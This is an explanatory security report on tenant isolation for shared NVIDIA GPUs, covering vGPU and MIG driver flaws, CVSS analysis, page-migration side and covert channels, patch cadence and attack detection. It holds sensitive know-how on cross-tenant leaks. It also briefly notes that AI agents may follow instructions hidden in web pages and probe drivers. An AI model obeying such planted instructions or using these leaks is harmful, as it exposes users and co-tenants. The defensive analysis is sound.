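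The host can also see less. Researchers read every position in the H100's 16 MB main register area from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero and 1,042 returned a value. This hides the tenant's work from a dishonest administrator, but it also gives an honest operator less information about what a suspicious tenant is doing with the card.

The protection has gaps on the tenant's side too. The guest's driver and the GSP exchange messages through memory that the host can read and change. They encrypt the contents but leave much of the metadata readable, so a hostile host could follow the pattern of the tenant's requests and perhaps reorder or repeat some. The readable metadata includes the number of slots a message occupies, the same field that GPUBreach forged. A host that changed that number might be able to attack the guest's driver, unless the driver's other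 checks caught the change.

Confidential computing can still protect tenants from each other. Microsoft points out that an attacker who escapes from a virtual machine to the host could normally read every other customer's virtual machine there. If those machines are confidential, the operator still loses control of the host, but the attacker finds the machines' memory encrypted.

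## What happens when virtual machines share one GPU?

An operator who can't give every tenant a whole GPU can use vGPU to divide one among several virtual machines. Each guest loads its own NVIDIA driver, but NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager stays on the host and takes requests from all of them. Passthrough takes NVIDIA's driver off the host, while vGPU leaves NVIDIA code there that every tenant can reach, so advice to run a workload in a virtual machine is incomplete if it doesn't distinguish between the two.

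### How vGPU divides a card

In its basic form, vGPU gives each guest a fixed share of the GPU's memory, and the guests take turns on the compute units. Each guest sees what looks like a smaller NVIDIA GPU of its own.

The manager controls what all the guests depend on, such as the division of memory and the order in which they take turns, and no guest can control these itself. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes the manager as multiplexing the guests' drivers, which means it fits the requests of several drivers onto one card.

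The manager comes with a build of NVIDIA's kernel driver for the host. This build is so similar to the guest driver that both can contain the same mistakes. For CVE-2026-24187, the use-after-free bug from May 2026, GCVE lists both the guest driver, in version 595.58.03, and the manager, in version 595.58.02.

### One request, from the guest to the host

Suppose a CUDA program in a guest wants to create a channel, the queue through which it will submit its work. The details vary with the hypervisor and the generation of GPU, but the request takes roughly this route:

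1. The program sends an ioctl to the NVIDIA driver in the guest kernel.
2. The guest driver can't set up the channel alone, because other guests use the same card. It writes a message with the type of request and its parameters into memory that the host can read, then signals the host.
3. The manager reads the message and works out which guest sent it. It has to check that the guest owns every object the message mentions and stays within its share of the GPU.
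4. The manager passes the request to the host's NVIDIA driver, which sets up the channel on the card.
5. The result returns to the guest driver and then to the program.

After that, the program can write commands and ring the doorbell without involving the host.

A tenant who controls the guest kernel can skip the first step and write the message directly. The guest driver's checks then protect the host no better than the CUDA libraries' checks protect the driver when tenants run in containers. The manager also has to copy each message before checking it, as gVisor does with a tenant's ioctls.

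Unlike VFIO's generic code, the manager has to process NVIDIA's own objects and commands for several tenants who don't trust each other. A mistake in step 3 could give one guest access to another's part of the GPU, and a memory error could give a guest control of the manager.

### Flaws that a guest could use

NVIDIA has disclosed both kinds of mistake. GCVE (2025) describes CVE-2025-23284 as a stack buffer overflow that a malicious guest could cause in the manager. The stack also holds the addresses of the code that the manager will run next, and NVIDIA lists code execution as a possible result. In August 2025, CISA knew of no exploitation but rated the technical impact as total.

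CVE-2026-24200 is a use-after-free, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* specifies that the freed memory was stack memory. Quarkslab exploited the same kind of flaw in the ordinary driver. Nothing public shows that the two flaws share a cause, but Quarkslab had suspected that similar mistakes remained.

| Year | Flaw | Mistake in the vGPU software | Worst result listed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CVE-2024-0085 | Ordinary users could run privileged operations on the host | Privilege escalation | GCVE (2024) |
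| 2024 | CVE-2024-0128 | A guest's user could access global resources | Privilege escalation | GCVE |
| 2025 | CVE-2025-23284 | Stack buffer overflow | Code execution | GCVE |
| 2025 | CVE-2025-23285 | A guest could access global resources | Denial of service | GCVE |
| 2025 | CVE-2025-23290 | A guest could read GPU-wide metrics | Data leak | GCVE (2025) |
| 2025 | CVE-2025-23352 | Use of a pointer that the code had never set | Code execution | *Security Bulletin* (2025) |
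| 2026 | CVE-2026-24200 | Use after free | Code execution | MITRE |
| 2026 | CVE-2026-24201 | Out-of-bounds access | Data tampering | GCVE (2026) |

"Global resources" presumably means resources that belong to the whole GPU or the host rather than to one guest. NVIDIA described a 2024 flaw and a 2025 flaw in almost the same words, although the first could lead to privilege escalation and the second only to denial of service. Permission mistakes recur here, as they do in the ordinary driver.

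CVE-2025-23290 is less serious but unusual. The metrics it exposed could reflect work in other virtual machines, so a tenant could learn something about another tenant just by querying the virtual GPU manager.

The manager also inherits flaws from the driver. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) lists CVE-2026-24182 and CVE-2026-24199, both of which let an attacker leave the driver's locks held. Quarkslab's exploit had the same side effect. If this happened in a vGPU host's driver, it could stall every guest on the card. However, the description doesn't show that a guest can reach the faulty code on the host, and a guest might be able to trigger the flaw only in its own copy of the driver.

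These descriptions also don't show how much control of the host an attacker would get. Some of the manager's code runs in the host kernel and, on Linux hosts, some runs in an ordinary process. An attacker who took over that process might need another flaw to control the kernel. NVIDIA's severity scores don't resolve this. The UAE Cyber Security Council gives CVE-2025-23352 a score of 7.8, which fits both a simple attack with unchanged scope and a difficult one that crosses from the guest to the host.

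### What a score of 9.9 implies

CVE-2026-47574 is the most severe of the 16 vGPU flaws in NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin. HardverFokusz.hu places it in the Linux vGPU manager and reports a score of 9.9, but doesn't describe the bug or what a guest could do with it.

If NVIDIA scored this flaw with CVSS 3.1, as it did the others, it must have decided that the damage could cross a security boundary, because a flaw with unchanged scope can't score more than 9.8. In this software, that is most likely the boundary between a guest and the host.

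A flaw that requires local access can't score more than 9.3 either. NVIDIA must have decided that someone could attack over a network, without much difficulty and without another user's help. For an attacker with an ordinary account who can do serious harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the calculation is:

| Step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Impact, with changed scope | 6.048 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.110 |
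| Sum and multiplier | (6.048 + 3.110) × 1.08 = 9.89 |
| Score, rounded up | 9.9 |

Other combinations of ratings also give 9.9, including one in which the attacker needs no account but does less harm. The network rating is odd for software that takes messages from guests on the same machine. NVIDIA may have been thinking of a customer who controls a rented guest remotely, or the manager may have an interface that other machines can reach.

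A tenant taking over the host would fit the score, but this is only inferred from how the score is calculated. Operators who use vGPU should still treat the flaw as a possible escape from a virtual machine and install the fix. The flaw could also matter to the NHN Cloud investigation, but ThreatRoundup reports that the company hasn't disclosed which flaws the attacker used, and its method of sharing GPUs isn't public.

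### What MIG divides

With basic vGPU, guests take turns on the same compute units. *Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with its A100 data centre card, instead divides the hardware into up to seven instances that work at the same time. Each instance has its own compute units and its own share of the GPU's memory and the large cache in front of it. A tenant's programs can't use up another instance's compute time or read its memory.

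The instances still share some hardware, although NVIDIA advertises their isolation as complete. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite earlier research that found a shared cache of address translations, and leaks through the GPU's memory system and its link to the host. The driver also has to set up the partitions correctly before the hardware can enforce them. Vulners' *CVE-2026-24197* describes an unsafe default in the part of the Linux driver that manages MIG, which could corrupt data or hang the GPU while someone was changing the partitions.

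Cybersecurity Help's *Insecure Default Initialization of Resource in NVIDIA vGPU software (Virtual GPU Manager)* (2026) rates that flaw low and lists both the Virtual GPU Manager and the ordinary driver as affected. Changing the GPU's partitions normally requires administrator rights, so a tenant probably couldn't do it. But an operator who changes them while customers are working could expose those customers to the flaw.

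Even if the operator gives each container its own MIG instance, every container sends its ioctls to the same nvidia.ko and nvidia-uvm.ko in the host kernel. A tenant with a working exploit for either module would control the kernel, and with it every instance on the card. MIG would not stop the attacks by Quarkslab or by Palmiotti and Lovejoy, because neither depended on sharing compute units or GPU memory with a victim.

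Operators can combine MIG with virtual machines in two ways. In *MIG-backed vGPU*, each guest gets a virtual GPU that runs on its own MIG instance. Tenants have separate guest drivers and compute units, but the manager still serves all of them. An operator can also pass a whole GPU to one virtual machine and divide it with MIG inside the guest. This keeps NVIDIA's driver off the host, but the programs in that guest share its kernel and driver, so it suits one customer with several jobs better than several customers.

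### A leak through page migration

*PAGE404* tested whether tenants in separate MIG instances can spy on each other. It used NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a 72-core Arm processor and a Hopper GPU through a very fast link. The attacker and victim had separate instances and no administrator rights, but they shared the host's driver, as MIG tenants in containers do. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, this was the strongest isolation available on the GH200, because NVIDIA doesn't support vGPU on Arm machines.

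The GPU in a GH200 can read main memory directly, but its own memory is faster. It therefore counts how often its programs use each region of main memory. By default, when a count reaches 256, the GPU notifies the UVM module, which moves the page the program used last into GPU memory.

The researchers modified NVIDIA's published driver to work out how the counters behave. There are 256 counters in eight groups of 32, and each counter covers 2 MB of main memory. When a group is full, the GPU reuses one of its counters and loses that counter's old count. All the MIG instances share these counters.

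This lets two programs exchange messages that the operator can't see. The receiver reads a page 254 times and waits. The sender then either uses enough other memory to push out the receiver's counter, which sends a 1, or does nothing, which sends a 0. The receiver reads the page twice more and checks whether it has moved. If it hasn't, the counter is gone and the receiver records a 1.

This *covert channel* carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, fast enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in about 0.03 seconds. Using two groups of counters raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second, with about 5% errors. Both programs have to cooperate, so an attacker must already have planted code in the victim's instance.

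The other leak is in the driver, and the victim doesn't have to cooperate. The UVM module handles every tenant's page migrations in the same queue as page faults, and it needs locks that other operations may hold. On an idle machine, a program can read main memory another 20 to 30 times between triggering a migration and the start of the transfer. The number rises when another tenant is using the driver. A spy that triggers migrations constantly can record these delays and compare them with recordings of known programs:

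| What the spy tried to identify | Number of candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA sample program | 25 | About 94% |
| Language model | 20 | About 94% |
| CPU benchmark that didn't use the GPU | 25 | About 89% |
| Language model, after training on a different cloud's GH200 | 20 | 72% |

Random guessing would identify 4% to 5%, so the delays carry information. The result for CPU programs is the most surprising, because it means a GPU tenant can learn about neighbours who don't use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute this leak to a Linux lock on a process's memory map. But each process has its own map and lock, so this doesn't explain how the victim's process could delay the spy's. The cause may be some other part of the kernel that both processes use.

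The spy also estimated how many tokens, or pieces of words, Google's small Gemma 3 1B model processed for each prompt. The estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average.

### How serious is that leak?

These attacks reveal which program is running and roughly how long it runs, but they don't read the victim's data or give the attacker control of anything. The attacker can identify only programs it has recorded in advance, and the tests had only one victim at a time. A busy server with several tenants would produce a much noisier signal.

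The language-model results depend on favourable conditions too. The largest models had about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than most commercial ones. The recordings included a GPU process starting up, but a commercial service usually keeps its model loaded for days. For the token estimates, the model handled one prompt at a time and took about 40 seconds to produce 128 tokens. A commercial server is much faster and processes many customers' prompts at once, which would make lengths harder to measure.

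NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue, calling it coarse and saying that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. "Coarse" is fair for the attacks the researchers demonstrated. But the NVLink argument misses the main problem, because the attack works through the counters and the driver and doesn't need tenants to share a link between GPUs.

The leak may also become more precise. Pages in the same 2 MB region share a counter, even if they belong to different tenants. An attacker could raise the count to just below 256, let the victim run, and see how many more reads it takes to move a page. The researchers estimate that this would reveal how many times the victim used its page, to within 5%. In some programs, such as cryptographic ones, that number can depend on a secret.

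### Do separate virtual machines stop the leaks?

Giving each guest its own driver would remove the shared queue that *PAGE404* exploited, but guests would still share the hardware counters. The delays might also reappear in the Virtual GPU Manager, a possibility that Nazaraliyev and colleagues raise but couldn't test on the GH200.

Two other papers from 2026 suggest that the problem isn't limited to the GH200's page counters, according to their summary of related work. Gu and colleagues found a leak between the parts of the cache that MIG is meant to separate. It appears when a program uses *memory barriers*, instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. *MIGraine*, by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, found a leak between MIG instances through page faults, even when the tenants had separate vGPUs.

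For an operator who sells slices of a GPU to virtual machines, *MIGraine* is the most important of these results. It concerns tenants with both separate drivers and separate hardware partitions, the strongest combination NVIDIA offers on a shared card. A leak between such tenants does far less damage than a flaw that gives a guest control of the manager. But an operator can fix the manager with an update, while a leak in shared hardware may last as long as the card.

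The arrangements below differ most in which NVIDIA code on the host handles input from tenants. gVisor would filter the requests that reach the driver in the first two rows.

| Arrangement | NVIDIA code on the host that takes tenant input | How the input arrives | What tenants share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared host driver | nvidia.ko and nvidia-uvm.ko | ioctls, memory mappings and page faults | The host kernel, the driver and the whole GPU |
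| MIG with containers | nvidia.ko and nvidia-uvm.ko | ioctls, memory mappings and page faults | The host kernel, the driver and the hardware that MIG doesn't divide |
| vGPU | The Virtual GPU Manager and the host driver it uses | Messages from each guest's driver | The hypervisor, the manager and the GPU, or only its undivided parts with MIG |
| Whole-GPU passthrough | None | Requests stay in the guest, and the host handles the device through VFIO | The hypervisor and the server, but not the GPU |

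## How should an operator run GPUs on a driver it cannot remove?

An operator who gives every tenant a virtual machine with a whole GPU still depends on NVIDIA's driver, which then runs in the guests instead of on the host. Replacements such as Nova aren't ready. In practice, the operator can decide who can reach the driver, how quickly to update it and how far to limit the damage a flaw in it can do. How much protection is worthwhile depends mainly on whose code the GPUs run.

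### Which design suits which tenant?

Nobody seems to have tested the possible designs against the same attackers, so the choices below follow from where the published attacks started and how far they got.

| Whose code runs | Design | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own staff | Containers on a shared host driver | A stolen account or malicious package leads to control of the host |
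| A downloaded model or an AI agent | gVisor inside a virtual machine with its own GPU | A driver flaw leads to control of that virtual machine |
| Outside customers who need whole GPUs | One virtual machine per customer, with passthrough | Flaws in the hypervisor or GPU firmware, and deliberate crashes |
| Outside customers who need part of a GPU | vGPU on MIG instances | Flaws in the Virtual GPU Manager, and leaks through shared hardware |

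Containers are a reasonable choice for an operator's own jobs, because they add little overhead and let many people share a machine. But a trusted colleague may still install a malicious package, which would give hostile code access to the driver, so these hosts need updates too.

Malicious code in a downloaded model usually has to work on many machines its author has never seen, so the author is unlikely to have matched an exploit to one operator's exact kernel and driver, as Quarkslab had to. gVisor alone should therefore stop most such code, and an operator who can't afford a virtual machine for each model could reasonably settle for gVisor.

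An AI agent is harder to contain because it writes new code as it works, can try again after a failure, and may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The developer of nvdriver used Claude to reverse-engineer the NVIDIA driver's calls, so an agent with GPU access may be able to find a flaw in the driver. Such an agent needs a virtual machine as much as an outside customer does.

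The evidence favours passthrough for outside customers, because it confines a driver exploit to the attacker's own guest. The evidence doesn't support selling them containers on a shared host driver, however carefully configured. vGPU is a compromise for customers who can't afford a whole GPU, and an operator who uses it should treat every serious flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager as urgent.

KBY Technologies suggests that customers ask their provider in writing how it isolates tenants from the driver and how fast it installs fixes. A customer in a container can partly check the answer about fixes, because CUDA programs need the host driver's version and can read it. But a hostile tenant can also read the version and look up which published flaws the host still has.

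### How long one fix took

An operator can't install a fix before NVIDIA releases it. Quarkslab published a timeline of its dealings with NVIDIA over the two flaws in its exploit:

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Quarkslab reports the flaws | 0 |
| 14 July | NVIDIA says it can't reproduce them | 26 |
| 28 July | Quarkslab sends a smaller test program | 40 |
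| 8 August | NVIDIA plans fixes by mid-January 2026 and asks Quarkslab to stay silent until then | 51 |
| 18 August | Quarkslab moves its deadline from 23 September to 23 October | 61 |
| 9 October | NVIDIA releases the fixes | 113 |
| 14 October | Quarkslab publishes its article | 118 |

Quarkslab refused to wait until January because researchers normally give a company 90 days. It offered 30 extra days if NVIDIA explained which products the flaws affected and whether the fixes would come as a separate update. NVIDIA then released the fixes about three months earlier than planned, most likely because of the deadline.

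Quarkslab's article, which includes the full exploit, came out five days after the fixes. An operator who took a week to update would have run an unpatched driver for two days after the exploit became public, and one who took 30 days would have run it for 25.

The bulletin also gave operators little idea of the danger, because it did not show that the two flaws could be exploited together. NVIDIA credited Quarkslab with only one of the flaws, and Quarkslab had to ask whether another entry was the use-after-free it had reported.

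### How often does a fleet have known flaws?

NVIDIA's five known display-driver bulletins from 9 October 2025 to 7 December 2026 came 111, 111, 134 and 68 days apart, which makes an average of 106. If a fleet always takes the same time to update, and that time is shorter than every gap, then:

*share of time with known flaws = days to update ÷ average days between bulletins*

A fleet that takes 30 days to patch therefore runs with publicly known flaws about 28% of the time (30 ÷ 106), compared with about 7% for one that takes seven days.

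The series may be missing a bulletin. Kovacs (2026), in *Adobe and Nvidia Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities*, reported that NVIDIA published several advisories in late August 2026. If one of them covered the display driver, the average gap would fall to about 85 days:

| Days to update | Share of time, five bulletins | Share of time, six bulletins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 8% |
| 14 | 13% | 17% |
| 30 | 28% | 35% |

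The date of the May bulletin is also slightly uncertain. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) lists 19 May, while OSG numbered its advisory 2026-05-18. This doesn't change the average, which depends only on the first and last dates and the number of bulletins.

The calculation assumes that every bulletin contains at least one flaw the fleet's tenants can exploit, that NVIDIA releases the fix the same day, and that all the hosts update together at the end of the delay. If an operator instead updates them evenly over 30 days, the average host is unpatched for 15 days after each bulletin, or 14% of the time. But a tenant who can start jobs on many hosts needs to find only one that is unpatched, so 28% is still the better figure for the fleet as a whole.

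An operator who ignores the bulletins and updates every 90 days does worse. A bulletin arrives at a random point in the cycle, so the average wait for the next update is 45 days, and hosts have known flaws roughly 40% of the time.

These percentages leave out flaws that the public doesn't know about, because nobody can say when an attacker first found them. NVIDIA took 113 days to fix the flaws that Quarkslab reported. Counting from the report, a fleet that updates seven days after the fix would have been vulnerable for 120 days, 16% less than the 143 days for a fleet that takes 30. Fast updates matter more than this 16% suggests, because they shorten the period when anyone can compare the old and new source code or download an exploit.

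Updating within 30 days may or may not have prevented the NHN Cloud breach. A fleet that did so would have had September's fixes before the first known attempt, but if the attacker used a newer flaw, there may have been no fix to install.

### Why updates take so long

Every GPU job on a host has to stop before a new driver can load, so operators usually *drain* the host by sending it no new jobs and waiting for the current ones to finish. An operator that allows two-week training runs therefore can't promise to update within seven days without stopping some of them early. Programs that regularly save their progress lose less work when stopped early, but saving takes time and storage.

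Restarting every host at once to update the driver would leave customers with no GPUs, so operators work in batches. If each batch contains a tenth of the fleet and takes a day, the whole update takes ten days. Larger batches shorten the update but leave more hardware idle and expose more customers to any fault in the new driver.

The CUDA libraries must match the new driver version, which NVIDIA's toolkit handles for most containers. With passthrough, the driver is installed in each guest, so the operator must rebuild the guest images and restart the virtual machines. A customer who administers the guest may never update the driver, though that mainly puts the customer's own data at risk.

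Some operators also wait for a third party to approve the fixed driver. Dassault Systèmes announced on 10 February (*January 2026*, 2026) that it had certified NVIDIA's fixed drivers for its engineering software, 13 days after the bulletin. A company that waits for such a notice and then needs seven more days takes 20 days in total, about 19% of the average gap. gVisor users face a similar wait when gVisor doesn't yet support the fixed version.

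A post on NVIDIA's support forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, shows how these delays combine. The writer manages 11 servers with 55 GPUs for a financial company, on a network with no outside connection. The servers run five different driver versions, and the writer asks which contain the fix. Any update requires an offline transfer and formal approval.

According to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)*, the flaw affects version 580.159.03 and earlier in the 580 series. The three servers on 580.65.06 therefore need an update, while the three on 580.173.02 don't. Another server uses the 575 series, which OSG doesn't list as receiving fixes, so it probably has to move to a different series. The remaining four use the 535 series, which received fixes in May, but Schock lists fixes for December's flaw only in the 580, 595 and 620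 series. An operator still on 535 has to find out whether that series is unaffected or NVIDIA has stopped releasing fixes for it.

Although the flaw requires local access, a disconnected system still needs the fix if it runs anything its owner doesn't fully trust, because a malicious model file can attack the driver without an internet connection. Isolation makes it much harder to send stolen data out, so these servers can reasonably wait longer for the fix than public cloud servers.

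OSG told its research sites to first update shared GPU machines, multi-user systems, hosts that run untrusted workloads, and GPU machines that take jobs from HTCondor, a system that distributes work across many computers. Most GPU hosts on a shared research network probably fit at least one of these descriptions, so the list mainly excludes private workstations, which sites can update later. OSG set no deadline beyond "as soon as operationally feasible".

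An operator that can't update in time can also stop running outsiders' jobs on unpatched hosts and keep those hosts for its own staff. This costs some revenue, but it keeps the people most likely to attack off the vulnerable machines.

### What else can reduce the risk?

The simplest measure is to keep programs that don't need a GPU away from the driver. Quarkslab notes that unprivileged users can send most of the requests the driver accepts. On a shared server, someone with an ordinary login may therefore be able to attack the driver without running a GPU job. The job scheduler can limit access to the device files to users with a GPU job running. This takes some work to set up but needs almost no effort afterwards.

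AI agents benefit most from this separation. The language model behind an agent needs a GPU, but the code that the agent writes usually doesn't. An operator can run the model on one machine and the agent's code in a sandbox on another, with only text passing between them. This requires a second machine and adds a short network delay, and it doesn't work for an agent that has to write or test CUDA code.

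Operators can treat downloaded models similarly. They can open an untrusted Pickle file in a sandbox without a GPU, save the weights in a format that holds only numbers, and load the new file on the GPU host. This won't work for models that need custom code.

Programs that do need a GPU should get only the device files for their own GPU and those every CUDA program requires. Leaving out graphics and profiling capabilities narrows what gVisor forwards to the driver, but has much less effect in an ordinary container. It breaks rendering and some measurement tools, so an operator with varied customers needs different settings for different jobs. Access to unrelated devices can also help an attacker, as the webcam did in Quarkslab's exploit.

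If an operator gives each host to one customer, an attacker who takes over the kernel finds no other customers there. But when a customer needs only one GPU on a server with eight, the other seven sit idle, and the operator would have to charge up to eight times as much to earn the same from the server. Dedicated hosts therefore suit customers who already rent whole servers.

They also reduce the harm of letting Linux halt after any oops, since a tenant who causes one on purpose would lose only their own work.

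An attacker who controls a host's kernel can read everything stored there. The current tenant's model weights have to be on the machine, but other customers' weights and the operator's master passwords don't. The operator can fetch a model when its job starts and give the host a temporary credential that works only for that job. Fetching makes large models slower to start, and the operator must also protect the service that issues the credentials. At Paperspace, one machine's credentials gave access to a whole cluster, which suggests that these measures are worth the trouble.

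Error correction and an IOMMU are also worth keeping on, even though GPUThor defeated both on an RTX A6000. Error correction lengthened the attack from about a minute to about four days, which justifies the lost memory and speed.

KBY Technologies advises operators to let GPU machines contact only the outside addresses their work requires. This makes stolen data harder to send out, though it doesn't protect the driver. A rule that blocks everything by default can break ordinary jobs by blocking DNS, which looks up the address for a name. Equipment outside the host has to enforce the rule, because an attacker who controls the host's kernel can switch off a firewall running there.

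### How would an operator notice an attack?

Some attacks on the driver leave visible traces. Quarkslab's exploit leaves an oops in the kernel log and a stuck driver even when it fails, so the attacker has to wait for a restart or move to another host. Several hosts with stuck drivers within a few days would be a strong warning, especially if the same tenant had used all of them.

The driver also reports errors in the kernel log as numbered *Xid* messages. For example, it reports when GPU code reads an invalid address, which could happen when someone is probing for a flaw, and when the card can't repair a memory error, which a Rowhammer attack could cause.

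Both are far more likely to have innocent causes. Programmers often make mistakes with memory addresses, memory chips wear out, and CloudRift's newer cards stopped responding without any attack. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 hosts each report one such error a month, or 12,000 a year. If an attacker causes five more, only about one error in 2,400 comes from an attack. Any large fleet will have the same problem, and staff who investigate every error will soon stop taking them seriously.

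Sorting the errors by tenant helps the operator tell a failing card from a possible attack. A failing card causes errors whoever is using it, while an attacker causes errors on one host after another. An honest customer's faulty program can cause the same pattern, so it doesn't prove an attack. An oops inside the driver deserves more attention than an Xid message. Even a badly written program shouldn't be able to crash kernel code, so an oops there means the driver has a bug, whether or not anyone triggered it on purpose.

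gVisor gives an operator another sign to watch, because it sees the requests that it refuses. A tenant who sends many unfamiliar control commands may be testing the driver. But a new version of CUDA can also send commands that gVisor doesn't know, and then many honest tenants would trigger the alarm on the same day.

A quiet attack may be detectable only from what the attacker does next. NHN Cloud published two outside addresses linked to its breach so customers could search their records for them. KBY Technologies warns that a match doesn't prove theft, and that customers who find no match may still have been breached, since the attacker may have used other addresses. ThreatRoundup advises customers who find a match to treat every password and key on that machine as stolen.

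Investigating an attack can take much longer than noticing it. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중* (이, 2026) reported on 7 December, eight days after the first known attempt, that NHN Cloud was still investigating the cause and the extent of the damage. An attacker who controls the kernel can change any log on the host, so the host has to send copies to another machine as events happen. The operator then pays to store them for months, and has to protect them because they show what customers were doing. If the copies suggest that a tenant controlled the kernel, the operator has to reinstall the host from a clean copy, because the attacker may have changed anything on its disks. The operator also has to replace every credential the host held and install the fixed driver.
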